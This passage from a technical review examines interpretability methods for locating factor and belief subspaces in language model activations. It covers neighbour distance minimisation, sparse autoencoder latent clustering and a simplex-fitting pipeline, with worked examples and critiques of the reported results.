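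The two-factor example from earlier shows the difference. The factors run independently in the original version, but in the chain, factor 2 changes its rule when factor 1 emits a 1. Both versions start from even beliefs about each factor, and the table gives the beliefs after one token.

| Token | Chance that factor 1 is in U | Independent: chance that factor 2 is in U | Independent: frequency of token | Chain: chance that factor 2 is in U | Chain: frequency of token |
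|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2/32 | 1 | 2/32 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 | 6/32 | 1/3 | 6/32 |
| C | 1/3 | 1 | 6/32 | 1 | 9/32 |
| D | 1/3 | 1/3 | 18/32 | 3/5 | 15/32 |

In both versions, two numbers are enough to represent the joint belief exactly after every token. In the independent version, the four points form a square, and each frequency is the product of one frequency per factor. In the chain, the beliefs about the two factors have a correlation of −0.44 across tokens, so tokens that make factor 1 likely to be in U tend to make factor 2 less likely to be in U.

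If a network stores the chain's two beliefs along perpendicular lines at equal scale, PCA returns axes about 35 degrees away from the true ones. ICA with whitening also fails, because it searches only among pairs of uncorrelated coordinates and the true pair is correlated.

ISA in Theis's sense instead merges the factors into a single two-dimensional block. Four points can come from two independent coordinates only if they form a parallelogram, and these do not. The single block describes the statistics correctly, but it doesn't show that the network could update the two beliefs separately.

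Real text probably contains many such links. Bad moods may be more common on rainy days, so beliefs about mood and weather would be correlated across a collection of diaries even if each diary gave separate evidence about both. A method that looks for the most independent subspaces can still return an answer, but Theis warns that a decomposition that is only "as independent as possible" isn't unique and depends on the measure of independence and the algorithm.

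Factors that run independently can look dependent if a researcher pools activations from different positions. In the independent version, both beliefs are exactly 1/2 before the first token, and neither is afterward. In an equal mixture of these two positions, both beliefs are therefore 1/2 in the same half of the cases. If they were independent, both would be 1/2 in only a quarter of the cases. Comparing activations at a single position avoids this problem, and using only late positions should reduce it.

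### Assumptions that could close the gap

Orthogonality can help if we drop the whitening step. When the factors' subspaces are orthogonal, the right answer is some rotation of the original space, so we can look for the rotation with the least dependence, even if some remains. The algorithm in the next section works in roughly this way. This method finds the true axes in the chain example. If we count each distinct value as a separate outcome, the summed entropy is 1.60 nats along those axes and at least 2.0 along any others.

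Searching for independent subspaces can also fail when the true factors are correlated. If two Gaussian factors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the axes at 45 degrees to the true ones are exactly independent, so the method would return the wrong axes with a perfect score for independence. Beliefs aren't Gaussian, but they may be close enough to Gaussian for the method to make the same error.

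A test based on how beliefs change fits the theory more closely. Under Shai and colleagues' condition, the new belief about each factor depends only on the token and the old belief about that factor, however strongly the factors' beliefs are correlated across contexts. Since researchers can see the tokens, they could search for subspaces in which the token and the current position predict the next position, and information from the other subspaces doesn't improve the prediction.

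Mixed coordinates generally fail this test. In the independent version, the beliefs (1/3, 1/6) and (1/4, 1/4) both sum to 1/2. After another token D they become (1/4, 1/7) and (1/5, 1/5), which sum to 11/28 and 2/5. The sum therefore can't be updated from its current value and the token alone, although each separate belief can. The test would be less decisive if the updates were nearly linear and the factors changed at the same rate, because a mixture of the two would follow almost the same rule.

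Interventions could also separate correlated factors, since an experimenter can create combinations of beliefs that rarely occur in the data. In the chain, replacing only the belief about factor 1 changes how likely factor 1 is to emit a 0 or a 1, but should not change the ratio of A to B or of C to D. Replacing only the belief about factor 2 should leave the total probability of A and B unchanged. Replacing a mixture of the two beliefs would generally change all three quantities. In ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which groups of tokens should behave like this, so a search would have to find the groups and the subspaces together.

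## Can the subspaces be found by minimising distances between neighbouring activations?

Neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) looks for a rotation of activation space that makes blocks of coordinates as independent of each other as possible. Huang and Hahn published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The method divides the whole space into these blocks at once.

### Features that exclude one another

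Huang and Hahn start from a toy model of superposition that other researchers introduced in 2022. A small network compresses a long list of features x into a shorter vector h, then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The 2022 work found that superposition appears only if features are sparse. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion may be the more fundamental condition. Two features that never occur together can have overlapping directions with little interference. If they often occur together, their vectors add up and may partly cancel, and the network can no longer recover the input.

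In the diary example, rain, snow and sunshine could be mutually exclusive features, and so could cheerful and gloomy moods, while any weather can go with any mood. The network should then put the weather features into one subspace, where they overlap, and the mood features into another, orthogonal subspace. Huang and Hahn think such groups occur throughout text. For instance, the previous token can't be two different tokens, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob.

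They tested this on a toy network with 12 dimensions and 40 features in two groups of 20. Each group was active 75% of the time, with one randomly chosen feature taking a value between 0 and 1. After training, features from the same group overlapped, features from different groups were orthogonal, and each group took up five dimensions. The result depends on how often the groups occur together. When each group was active only 25% of the time, both were active in about 6% of inputs, and the orthogonality weakened. With four groups and only ten dimensions, two groups were in superposition with each other after training.

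Beliefs fit this assumption only partly. A Mess3 factor is in only one of its three hidden states at a time, but a belief usually assigns some probability to all three, so it lies inside the triangle and not on one of three lines. For such data, the argument for NDM has to rely on statistical independence.

### The neighbour objective

NDM learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and may reflect) the activations, and cuts the rotated coordinates into S blocks. Write ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ for the part of the nth rotated activation that lies in block s. For every activation and every block, the algorithm finds the activation n* that is closest within that block. It then adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce

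(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖

An activation can have a different nearest neighbour in each block. Among a thousand diary pages, few may match a given page in both weather and mood, but many will match it in weather alone, and many others in mood alone. If one block holds the weather and another the mood, the page will therefore have close neighbours in each block. If each block mixes the two, a close neighbour has to match in both.

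The square from the previous section illustrates this. For a single coordinate and a large sample of N activations, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is the width of the distribution divided by 2N. Along the factors' axes, both widths are 2, so with 1,000 activations the two average distances add up to 0.0020. Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, both widths are 2√2, and the sum rises to 0.0028.

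A standard estimate of entropy also uses neighbour distances, through their average logarithm. As in the square, lower entropy within the blocks means lower total correlation between them, so NDM also amounts to a search for independent blocks, though Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic. NDM minimises the distances themselves, and using their logarithms instead did not help in preliminary experiments.

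Minimising distances rather than their logarithms can select the wrong subspaces when factors have different scales. Suppose two independent factors are spread evenly over discs of radius 1 and 3. If each disc has its own two-dimensional block, the average neighbour distances for 10,000 activations add up to about 0.0354. If each block instead takes one coordinate from each disc, they add up to about 0.0337. Minimising this sum therefore selects the mixed blocks, although only the separate ones are independent. For discs, this happens whenever one radius is more than about 2.4 times the other. Using logarithms would select the separate blocks. Huang and Hahn's toy experiments don't test for this problem directly, because all their features have the same range of values.

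### How NDM chooses the size of the blocks

Gradient descent can adjust the rotation but not the number of blocks or their sizes. NDM therefore starts with many small blocks of equal size and merges some of them during training. At regular intervals, it estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divides it by the number of dimensions in the pair. The division roughly corrects for larger blocks being able to share more information. NDM then merges each pair whose value is above a threshold, up to a limit on the number of merges at a time. The search for neighbours continues in the merged blocks, and training ends when no pair is above the threshold.

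In the disc example, the two mixed blocks share 0.29 nats of mutual information, or 0.072 per dimension. This is above the 0.04 threshold used in the toy experiments, so NDM would merge the blocks and return both factors together. That fails to separate the factors, but at least it doesn't divide them wrongly.

For the toy network with two groups, NDM started with six blocks of two dimensions. After 60,000 training steps, each block depended on only one group, and merging then produced two blocks of six dimensions, one per group. NDM also found the right number and sizes of blocks for four groups in 12 dimensions. In two larger networks, with 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64, the result was nearly correct, but a few blocks still mixed groups.

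Huang and Hahn trace these errors mainly to the rotation, which tends to get stuck. To get these results, they had to find badly fitting pairs of blocks every 3,000 steps and scramble them at random. They also had to limit each search for neighbours to a handful of activations, and they don't know why.

### Five tests on GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with a 768-dimensional residual stream, because other researchers had already traced a few of its computations in detail.

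One of these completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Attention heads first copy each name to the token after it. Later heads bring information about the repeated name, John, to the second "John" and from there to the last token, where it stops the model from repeating "John". The other computation handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which the model favours endings above 32. Each test targets one piece of information at a point where the model has finished gathering it and has not yet used it (layers count from zero):

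1. the previous token, after layer 4
2. whether the repeated name came first or second, after layer 6
3. the same information at the last token, after layer 8
4. the repeated name itself at the last token, after layer 8
5. the last two digits of the starting year, after layer 9

For each test, they wrote a second version of every prompt with different target information, for example by swapping the order of the names. They then used subspace patching, which has its own pitfalls, to replace one block at a time with its value from the second version, and measured how much the output changed, averaged over 1,000 prompts. If one block holds the information, patching it should produce nearly all of the effect.

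To measure how concentrated the effects are, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For effects Δ₁ to Δ_S in S blocks, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all S blocks have the same effect and (S − 1)/S if only one has any. With four blocks, effects of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.5. Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. In the test with years, the coefficient was 0.72. Patching one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of valid endings by 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5.4 points.

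A block could have a large effect simply because it has many dimensions or contains most of the variance. They therefore repeated the calculation with each effect divided by the block's dimension, and again with each effect divided by its variance. The overall score is the average of all 15 coefficients. The other columns here are averages over the five tests:

| How the blocks were chosen | Plain effects | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
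|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA, strongest directions in the smallest blocks | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| PCA, strongest directions in the largest blocks | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| No rotation | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

NDM clearly does better than PCA and random rotations, but its lead over the clustered SAE latents comes almost entirely from the two corrected scores. On plain effects, the clusters scored higher than NDM in both tests after layer 8, by 0.73 to 0.63 for the order of the names and by 0.74 to 0.50 for the name. After the correction for variance, they still scored higher for the order of the names, by 0.54 to 0.38, and PCA also beat NDM there with 0.51. NDM did best on the previous token, with coefficients of about 0.9 on all three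 measures. Patching one block changed the gap between the scores of the two names by 3.60, and no other block changed it by more than 0.03.

### How much depends on the settings

The score of 0.71 is the best of 24 combinations of settings, which Huang and Hahn compared on these same five tests without holding out a circuit to check the best one. This probably inflates NDM's score a little, but I don't think it explains why NDM beat the SAE clusters. The 24 scores range from 0.52 to 0.71, with a median of 0.63, and 22 of them are above the SAE clusters' score of 0.56, which was itself the best of 13 settings.

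The results also depend on the choice of text, which is more worrying. All 24 runs used activations from MiniPile, a varied collection of documents. When Huang and Hahn switched to OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, the winning settings scored only 0.61, and the five others they tried scored between 0.54 and 0.60. Results got worse on every test except the one for the previous token. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile's greater diversity helps. This would make sense for a method that looks for independence, since two factors can be nearly independent in one collection of texts and strongly linked in another. But it also means that the blocks depend on the text as well as the network.

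### What the blocks seem to encode

Huang and Hahn also interpreted the blocks by hand. They collected about 1.2 million activations for each of four layers. To interpret one activation in one block, they looked up the others that point in nearly the same direction within that block and checked what the texts that produced them had in common.

After layer 4, for example, the token "a" in a passage about software licences, where the previous token was "under", had different neighbours in different blocks. In one block, its neighbours were other cases of the token "a". In another, they were tokens that also followed "under". In a third, they were all at around the 118th position in their texts, and in a fourth, they came from passages about licences and permission. Each of these blocks played the same role for other inputs. The block for the previous token also had the largest effect in the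 patching test, which supports this interpretation of it.

This layer has 11 blocks, and the rest are less tidy:

| Apparent content after layer 4 | Blocks | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Current token and other recent context | 5 | 512 |
| Repetition of a token | 1 | 64 |
| Previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Position | 1 | 32 |
| Topic | 1 | 32 |
| No clear reading | 2 | 64 |

Two-thirds of the space belongs to five blocks that all encode the last few tokens in slightly different ways, so these blocks can't be independent of one another. The block for repetition also seems to encode the current token when nothing has been repeated. Huang and Hahn suspect that the partition failed to separate repetition from the current token.

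After layer 9, four of the 13 blocks have no clear interpretation. In some small blocks, nearly all activations point the same way and differ only in length, so searching by direction finds nothing specific. Yet one such block, after layer 8, had the largest effect of any block in the third test, 2.31 compared with 0.78 for the next largest. It would help to know how often people find a theme in random blocks of the same size.

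### Memory against context in larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Nobody had traced suitable circuits in these models, so they used prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. One prompt, for example, states that Max Planck's Nobel Prize was for literature, then names Planck a second time and breaks off just before the field of the prize. The model will answer "Physics" if it relies on its training and "Literature" if it copies from the prompt.

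They patched in activations from two altered prompts. In one, an invented name replaces Planck's in both places, so the model has no stored information about the person. In the other, the invented name replaces only the first mention, so the false statement is no longer about Planck. The tests covered 552 prize winners for Qwen and 719 for Gemma.

Without patching, Qwen gave the answer from the text about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional block from the first altered prompt raised this to 100%, while patching the same block from the second altered prompt did not change the answers. A 64-dimensional block showed the opposite pattern and affected only the copying. Gemma also had blocks that affected one route and hardly affected the other. With PCA, random rotations or no rotation, blocks that affected one route tended to affect the other too.

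The 256-dimensional block seemed to encode a laureate's field, such as economics, once the name was specific enough to identify the person. When only the first name had appeared, the block encoded little more than "first name". Another block seemed to hold the field of a person mentioned earlier.

These results show that NDM runs on larger models and finds blocks with distinct effects, but they are weaker evidence than the GPT-2 tests. There is no known circuit to check the blocks against, and Huang and Hahn urge caution for this reason. They also tried several settings for each model and kept the best, but don't say how they chose it. Both models are very small by the standards of 2026. Training NDM took about eight hours per layer on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, so compute alone doesn't rule out trying larger models.

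### Factors that NDM would miss

NDM forces its blocks to be orthogonal, so they are no evidence that the true subspaces are orthogonal, as the Factored World Hypothesis predicts. If the true subspaces are not orthogonal, as Ehrlich and colleagues found for interacting agents, no rotation can give each factor its own block without some leakage.

The blocks are also coarse. In GPT-2 they started at 32 dimensions and could only grow, and in the larger models they started at 64 or 72. A belief about a Mess3 factor takes two dimensions, so 16 such factors would fit into the smallest block. Huang and Hahn expect that models also keep small variables, such as sentiment, in tiny subspaces, and they list finer partitions as future work. They also tried repeatedly splitting the whole space into a tree of larger and smaller subspaces, but this took longer and did no better.

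Finally, NDM can't keep strongly correlated factors apart, because of its merging step. When Huang and Hahn designed the test with prize winners, they avoided the facts about cities in their data set, RAVEL, such as country and continent. A city's country determines its continent, so they expected NDM to merge the two even if the model stored them separately. NDM would also merge separate beliefs, like those in the chain example of the previous section, if they were correlated strongly enough.

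### Regions in place of blocks

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, also divide up the whole of activation space, but into local regions. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, treats the activations as many overlapping Gaussian clouds. Each cloud k has a centre μₖ and a few directions of variation, the columns of a matrix Wₖ:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

An activation is then described by its cloud and its offset z from the cloud's centre. They fitted up to 32,000 clouds with ten directions each to activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One cloud, for example, covers film genres, and its directions separate fantasy from detective stories. Another covers the single token "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from committees.

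The method did well on a benchmark that tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as its continent. On Gemma it scored 85.7% for continents, compared with 71.7% for SAEs, 70.0% for PCA and 84.2% for a strong supervised method. However, a supervised step used labels to choose which clouds and directions to edit. The centres alone were enough for these attributes, but for tracking the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the score fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions.

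For independent factors, though, regions have the same drawback as a joint representation. Each cloud describes the whole activation, so if each of five factors has ten typical values, the method needs 100,000 clouds to cover the combinations. It also can't separate the factors inside a cloud, because the coordinates of a Gaussian can rotate freely, as Shafran and colleagues point out. Their method seems better suited to alternative sources, where only one is present at a time. If it is clear which one is present, each source could have its own cloud with its own small subspace.

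Shafran and colleagues cite NDM but don't include it in their main comparisons. A direct comparison on countries and continents would be interesting, since Huang and Hahn expected their own method to struggle there.

### The missing test on known factors

None of these experiments shows whether NDM can find beliefs. The natural test would be to run it on the five-factor transformers of Shai and colleagues and compare its blocks with the subspaces they located by varying one factor at a time. As of early December 2026, neither this test nor any use of NDM on a model larger than Gemma-2-2B has turned up. In November 2026, Ehrlich and colleagues still called finding beliefs without the ground truth the decisive next step, and suggested sparse dictionary learning for it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to the missing test, but it checks a different method, on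 a toy model with known belief geometry.

There is some reason to expect NDM to work on the five-factor data. After three tokens, a belief about a Mess3 factor can take at most 27 values. If the network stores these beliefs accurately, nearly every activation in a sample of 100 from that position has a close match in the correct plane. A plane that mixes two such factors has up to 729 distinct points, and only about one activation in eight would have a match there. With too large a sample, such as 10,000 activations, almost all would have a match in the mixed plane too, and the objective could no longer distinguish it from the correct plane.

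Because the activations occupy only a small part of the residual stream, NDM could pair each coordinate of a belief with an unused dimension and split one factor across two blocks. For a disc of radius 1 and 1,000 activations, this reduces the average neighbour distance from 0.028 in one block to 0.001 in each of two. The merging step would then have to reunite the blocks, but the disc's two coordinates share only 0.036 nats per dimension of the combined blocks, just below the threshold of 0.04.

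Running PCA first and keeping only the main components would remove the empty directions. Whitening these components would also equalise the scales of the factors if they are independent. But if the beliefs are correlated, as in the chain, whitening would destroy the right angles that NDM relies on.

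## Can the directions found by sparse autoencoders be grouped into factor subspaces?

Researchers have already trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on many language models, so it would be convenient to build factor subspaces from their latents. Each latent is a single direction, but several can span a plane. Researchers would have to work out which latents belong together and whether the plane they span represents a belief. Clusters of SAE latents came second to NDM in Huang and Hahn's tests on GPT-2, but SAEs allow for superposition, which a fixed orthogonal split does not.

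### How sparsity breaks up a plane

In principle, an SAE can represent a belief about a Mess3 factor with two latents. The SAE adds a constant offset to its output, and this offset can sit at the corner of the belief triangle where the first hidden state is certain. One latent can then point from that corner to the second corner, and the other from that corner to the third. If their activations equal the probabilities of the second and third states, the SAE's output is exactly the belief. But both latents are then active at nearly every token, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

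A circle shows what the SAE may do instead. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the loss is the squared error plus a penalty λ for each active latent. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can rebuild every point exactly, but almost every point needs two of them. With more latents, the SAE can use only the nearest one and accept a small error:

| Evenly spaced latents | Angle between neighbours | Cosine of that angle | Average squared error with one active latent |
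|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 | 0.006 |

A second active latent adds λ to the loss, so with 24 latents, using only one gives a lower loss whenever λ is above 0.006. Covering a continuous feature with many directions, each active on a small region, is called tiling. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates it with SAEs of 4, 8 and 24 latents trained on a circle, where tiling slightly lowered the total loss. The extra latents used for tiling may leave fewer for rarer features.

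### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of clustering SAE latents to recover multidimensional features. They look for features that no rotation can split into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They argue that a sparsity penalty will lead an SAE to represent such a feature with many latents that have similar directions. In its simplest form, their method links any two latents whose cosine similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected group as one feature. It then reconstructs the activations from that group alone and uses PCA to show their shape.

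With a threshold of 0.5, this method would link the latents into a single ring in the table's 8-latent and 24-latent cases, but would leave them unconnected in the 4-latent case. It therefore works only if the SAE has tiled the feature finely enough.

In GPT-2 Small, Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Their clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score for how hard a cluster is to split. Combining the score's two measures differently moved the months down to 105th. The researchers had already spotted the circles by eye, and they were unsure why they hadn't found more interpretable features of this kind.

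They also tested whether a plane found this way affects the output. They asked Mistral 7B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and moved the activation to a different day on the circle. At layer 8, the answer for the new day then outscored the original answer by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane they found with labels. When they reused both planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still worked (2.32), but the plane found with labels did not. They found the SAE plane without labels but needed them to place the days around the circle.

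However, a circle in the activations doesn't show how the network computes. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B calculates which month comes six months after August. Although the model represents months in a circle, it adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The weekday circle may also be a poor guide to what beliefs look like. A belief split evenly between two days should lie midway between them, as it would in a Mess3 triangle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more evenly balanced, the activations moved along one day's radius towards the centre of the circle, and hardly at all towards the other day. At an even split, their distance from the centre was 21–27%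 smaller than when the sentence named one day with certainty. This isn't a clean test of beliefs, since a sentence about a flight that leaves on both days describes a schedule, not uncertainty about the day. But it suggests that the space between two days on the circle may not represent anything in the model.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) define an SAE as capturing a k-dimensional feature if a fixed group of at most k latents can reconstruct it everywhere. They prove that an SAE with an idealised encoder and a low reconstruction error does this if k latents span the feature's subspace and every two directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a plane, the limit is 1/3, so any two directions must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. A third latent in the same plane breaks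 this condition, because at least two of any three lines in a plane are within 60 degrees of each other.

If an SAE has more latents than it needs, it can fail to capture a feature in two ways. The feature may shatter, so that each latent covers its own region and few are active together. Or it may be diluted, so that several redundant latents cover each region and their regions overlap. Both allow accurate reconstruction, so a low reconstruction error doesn't distinguish between them.

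Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each. They examined features such as temperature, age, colour and the day of the week. Accuracy kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each feature spans, which suggests dilution. Most of the SAEs represented the year with some latents for its last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for its decade.

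Different SAEs had different latents, but the arrangement of activations for a given feature was very similar across SAEs. This is a good reason to study groups of latents, and it means the choice of SAE may matter less than comparing individual latents would suggest.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by their joint activity and ignore their directions. They record only whether each latent a is active (sₐ = 1) or inactive (sₐ = −1), then fit an Ising model, which physicists originally used to describe magnets:

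P(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ab sₐ s_b + Σ hₐ sₐ )

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. hₐ accounts for how often latent a is active. The coupling J_ab is zero exactly when a and b are independent given the state of all other latents. Latents that capture a feature together should have positive couplings, latents that shatter it should have negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture of both. The method therefore groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, then uses PCA to check that each group has few dimensions.

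Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with other measures, using the three most relevant latents for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three features clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is. The cosine similarity of directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate them clearly. This test was very small, with nine latents that the researchers had chosen using labels. Without labels, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping an unreliable workaround and would prefer a dictionary built from multidimensional features.

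Like NDM, grouping latents by joint activity could merge two correlated factors even if the network stores them in perpendicular subspaces, because the Ising model removes only indirect links between latents. Clustering by direction avoids this, because the latents for the two factors stay perpendicular even when beliefs about the factors are strongly correlated. Clustering by direction has trouble when the subspaces overlap, but grouping by joint activity could still separate them. Both methods could fail when the factors are correlated and their subspaces overlap.

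### A pipeline for finding beliefs

Matthew Levinson, an independent researcher with funding and computing resources from Simplex, adapts clustering by direction to beliefs in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Take the direction of every latent in an SAE.
2. Divide these directions into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. This method, k-subspace clustering, resembles ordinary k-means clustering but replaces the central point of each cluster with a subspace.
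3. Rebuild part of each activation from the latents in one group, and fit a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) to the results. AANet, the neural network that does this, describes each point as a weighted average of a few extreme points. The weights are never negative and add up to one, like a belief over hidden states.
4. Repeat the fit with different numbers of corners, and look for the number beyond which extra corners hardly reduce the error.

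Unlike a cosine threshold, k-subspace clustering can put perpendicular latents in the same group. But any two directions span a plane, so two latents alone give no evidence that they belong together. The method needs at least three latents in each plane, so it wouldn't work on an SAE that captured every belief with the minimum number of latents.

### The test on five known factors

Levinson first tried the pipeline on a small transformer trained on three Mess3 factors and two Bloch Walk factors, the same kinds that Shai and colleagues used. The transformer had three layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. It predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing among the 432 possible tokens. The SAEs had 256 latents and kept a fixed number of them active at each token.

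Each of the five factors matched a different cluster, and a sixth cluster contained only noise. On held-out data, the clusters predicted the beliefs about the three Mess3 factors with an R² of 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31, and the beliefs about the two Bloch Walks with 0.58 and 0.55, for a mean of 0.61. The simplex fit also gave the correct number of corners, three, for the Mess3 factors.

These numbers may partly reflect clusters that encode the current sub-token rather than beliefs. Levinson's Mess3 factors change state less often than those of Shai and colleagues and emit the matching sub-token more reliably, so the current sub-token usually indicates the right corner of the triangle. A cluster that encoded only this sub-token could therefore achieve a fairly high R². Comparing the clusters with a predictor that uses only the current sub-token would show how much more they encode.

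The figures also come from the best of many settings, which was layer 1 with 12 active latents and six clusters. Levinson trained SAEs on each layer with 13 different limits on the number of active latents. None of the runs used labels, but Levinson probably chose the best one by how well it matched the true beliefs, which would make the choice itself supervised. In that case, the experiment shows that one of the runs recovered all five factors, but on a real model nobody would know which run to trust. Locatello and colleagues met the same problem with image models. A stronger test would choose the setting by a rule that needs no labels, or report the results for all settings.

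Some individual latents are also hard to assign to one factor. In the best cluster, with an R² of 0.89, one latent was most active near the same corner of all three Mess3 triangles and near the centre of both Bloch Walk discs. Another was active on the opposite side of the triangles and at the edges of the discs. The two latents tile the cluster's own triangle, as Bhalla and colleagues would expect. But both also respond to the other four factors, and grouping latents can't separate factors that are mixed within a single latent.

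### Why the factors seemed to share directions

Levinson found that the principal components that best displayed one factor also separated the sub-tokens of at least one other. One pair of components displayed three factors at once. This is surprising because Shai and colleagues found nearly perpendicular planes for the same kinds of factors.

The difference may come partly from PCA, which can mix perpendicular factors if they vary equally. The vary-one analysis of Shai and colleagues avoids this problem. However, Levinson's five factors all have different settings, which should make their variances differ and help PCA separate them.

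The results also come from different layers, layer 1 for Levinson and the last of four for Shai and colleagues. An early layer may still hold evidence from separate tokens that the network has not yet combined into beliefs. Training may matter too, since the planes that Shai and colleagues found became nearly perpendicular only during training. Or the factors in Levinson's network may really overlap, as Ehrlich and colleagues found for interacting agents. Varying one factor at a time in that network would settle whether they do.

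### Thirteen candidates in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson then applied the pipeline to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using a published SAE with 16,384 latents. Dividing the latents into 512 and then 768 clusters produced 13 candidates, 11 with three corners and two with four. Each candidate contained between 4 and 26 latents. Levinson also divided the latents at random into clusters of the same sizes. Three of these random clusters passed the same geometric screening, so perhaps three of the 13 candidates passed by chance as well.

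Levinson's main test was whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the model's output better than any single latent does. For each of the 50 tokens whose predicted log-probabilities varied most, Levinson fitted linear models to predict the log-probability, one from the position and one from each latent in the cluster. Points near the corners were tested separately from points in the interior. The interior points are more informative, because one specialised latent may be enough near a corner.

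Three real clusters passed near the corners and four in the interior. Two of them passed both tests, so five passed at least one. None of the null clusters passed either. (A caption in the paper mentions a null cluster that passed in the interior, but the figures beneath it show none.) The table gives the share of tokens that the position predicted better than the best latent:

| Cluster | Latents | Apparent subject | Near corners | Interior | Steering score |
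|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | Content words, function words, technical terms | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | Syntactic complexity | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | Syntactic role | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | Grammatical person and complexity | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | Grammatical person | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Null | 51 | – | 0% | 0% | 0.358 |
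| Null | 47 | – | 6% | 0% | 0.150 |
| Null | 17 | – | 22% | 0% | 0.272 |

Levinson treats the contrast between five passes and none as the central result, but three null clusters are too few to establish it. If the five passes were assigned at random among the 16 clusters, all three null clusters would fail 29% of the time. The p-values, some of them below 10⁻¹⁵, don't solve this problem. Each compares predictions for 50 tokens within a single cluster, and these predictions aren't independent because they come from the same passages. Two of the null clusters are also much larger than any real candidate, so they have more latents from which to pick the best.

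Passing the test doesn't show that a cluster encodes a belief, either. A position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers and a latent supplies only one, so the position can do better for any feature that needs two. A tiled circle of weekdays should pass easily, because each latent covers only part of the circle. The test excludes only clusters in which one latent already contains all the useful information. A cluster that combines several unrelated distinctions might also pass, which Levinson suggests as a possible explanation for the 26-latent cluster. The null clusters are random combinations and they failed, which is some evidence against this explanation. Comparing the position with the best pair of latents would be a stricter test.

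### Steering towards a corner

Levinson also tried to change the model's output by pushing its activations towards a chosen corner, and used another language model to judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. The test covered only eight of the real clusters, because the judge could not recognise the descriptions of the other five reliably enough. For each cluster, Levinson reported the best result over three strengths and three ways of applying the push. The highest score was 0.419, but a null cluster scored 0.358, higher than seven of the eight real clusters.

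Cluster 768_596 has the highest score and is the only one that both passed a prediction test and could be steered. Its corners appear to stand for the third, first and second person, but the evidence that the triangle represents a belief about grammatical person is thin. In the interior of the triangle, position had an R² of about zero, while the best single latent had 0.09. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in ordinary text, although about 78% of the points near a corner were near that one. Each corner also depends almost entirely on one latent, and the automatic descriptions of these three latents mention programming, charitable donations and conversational phrases.

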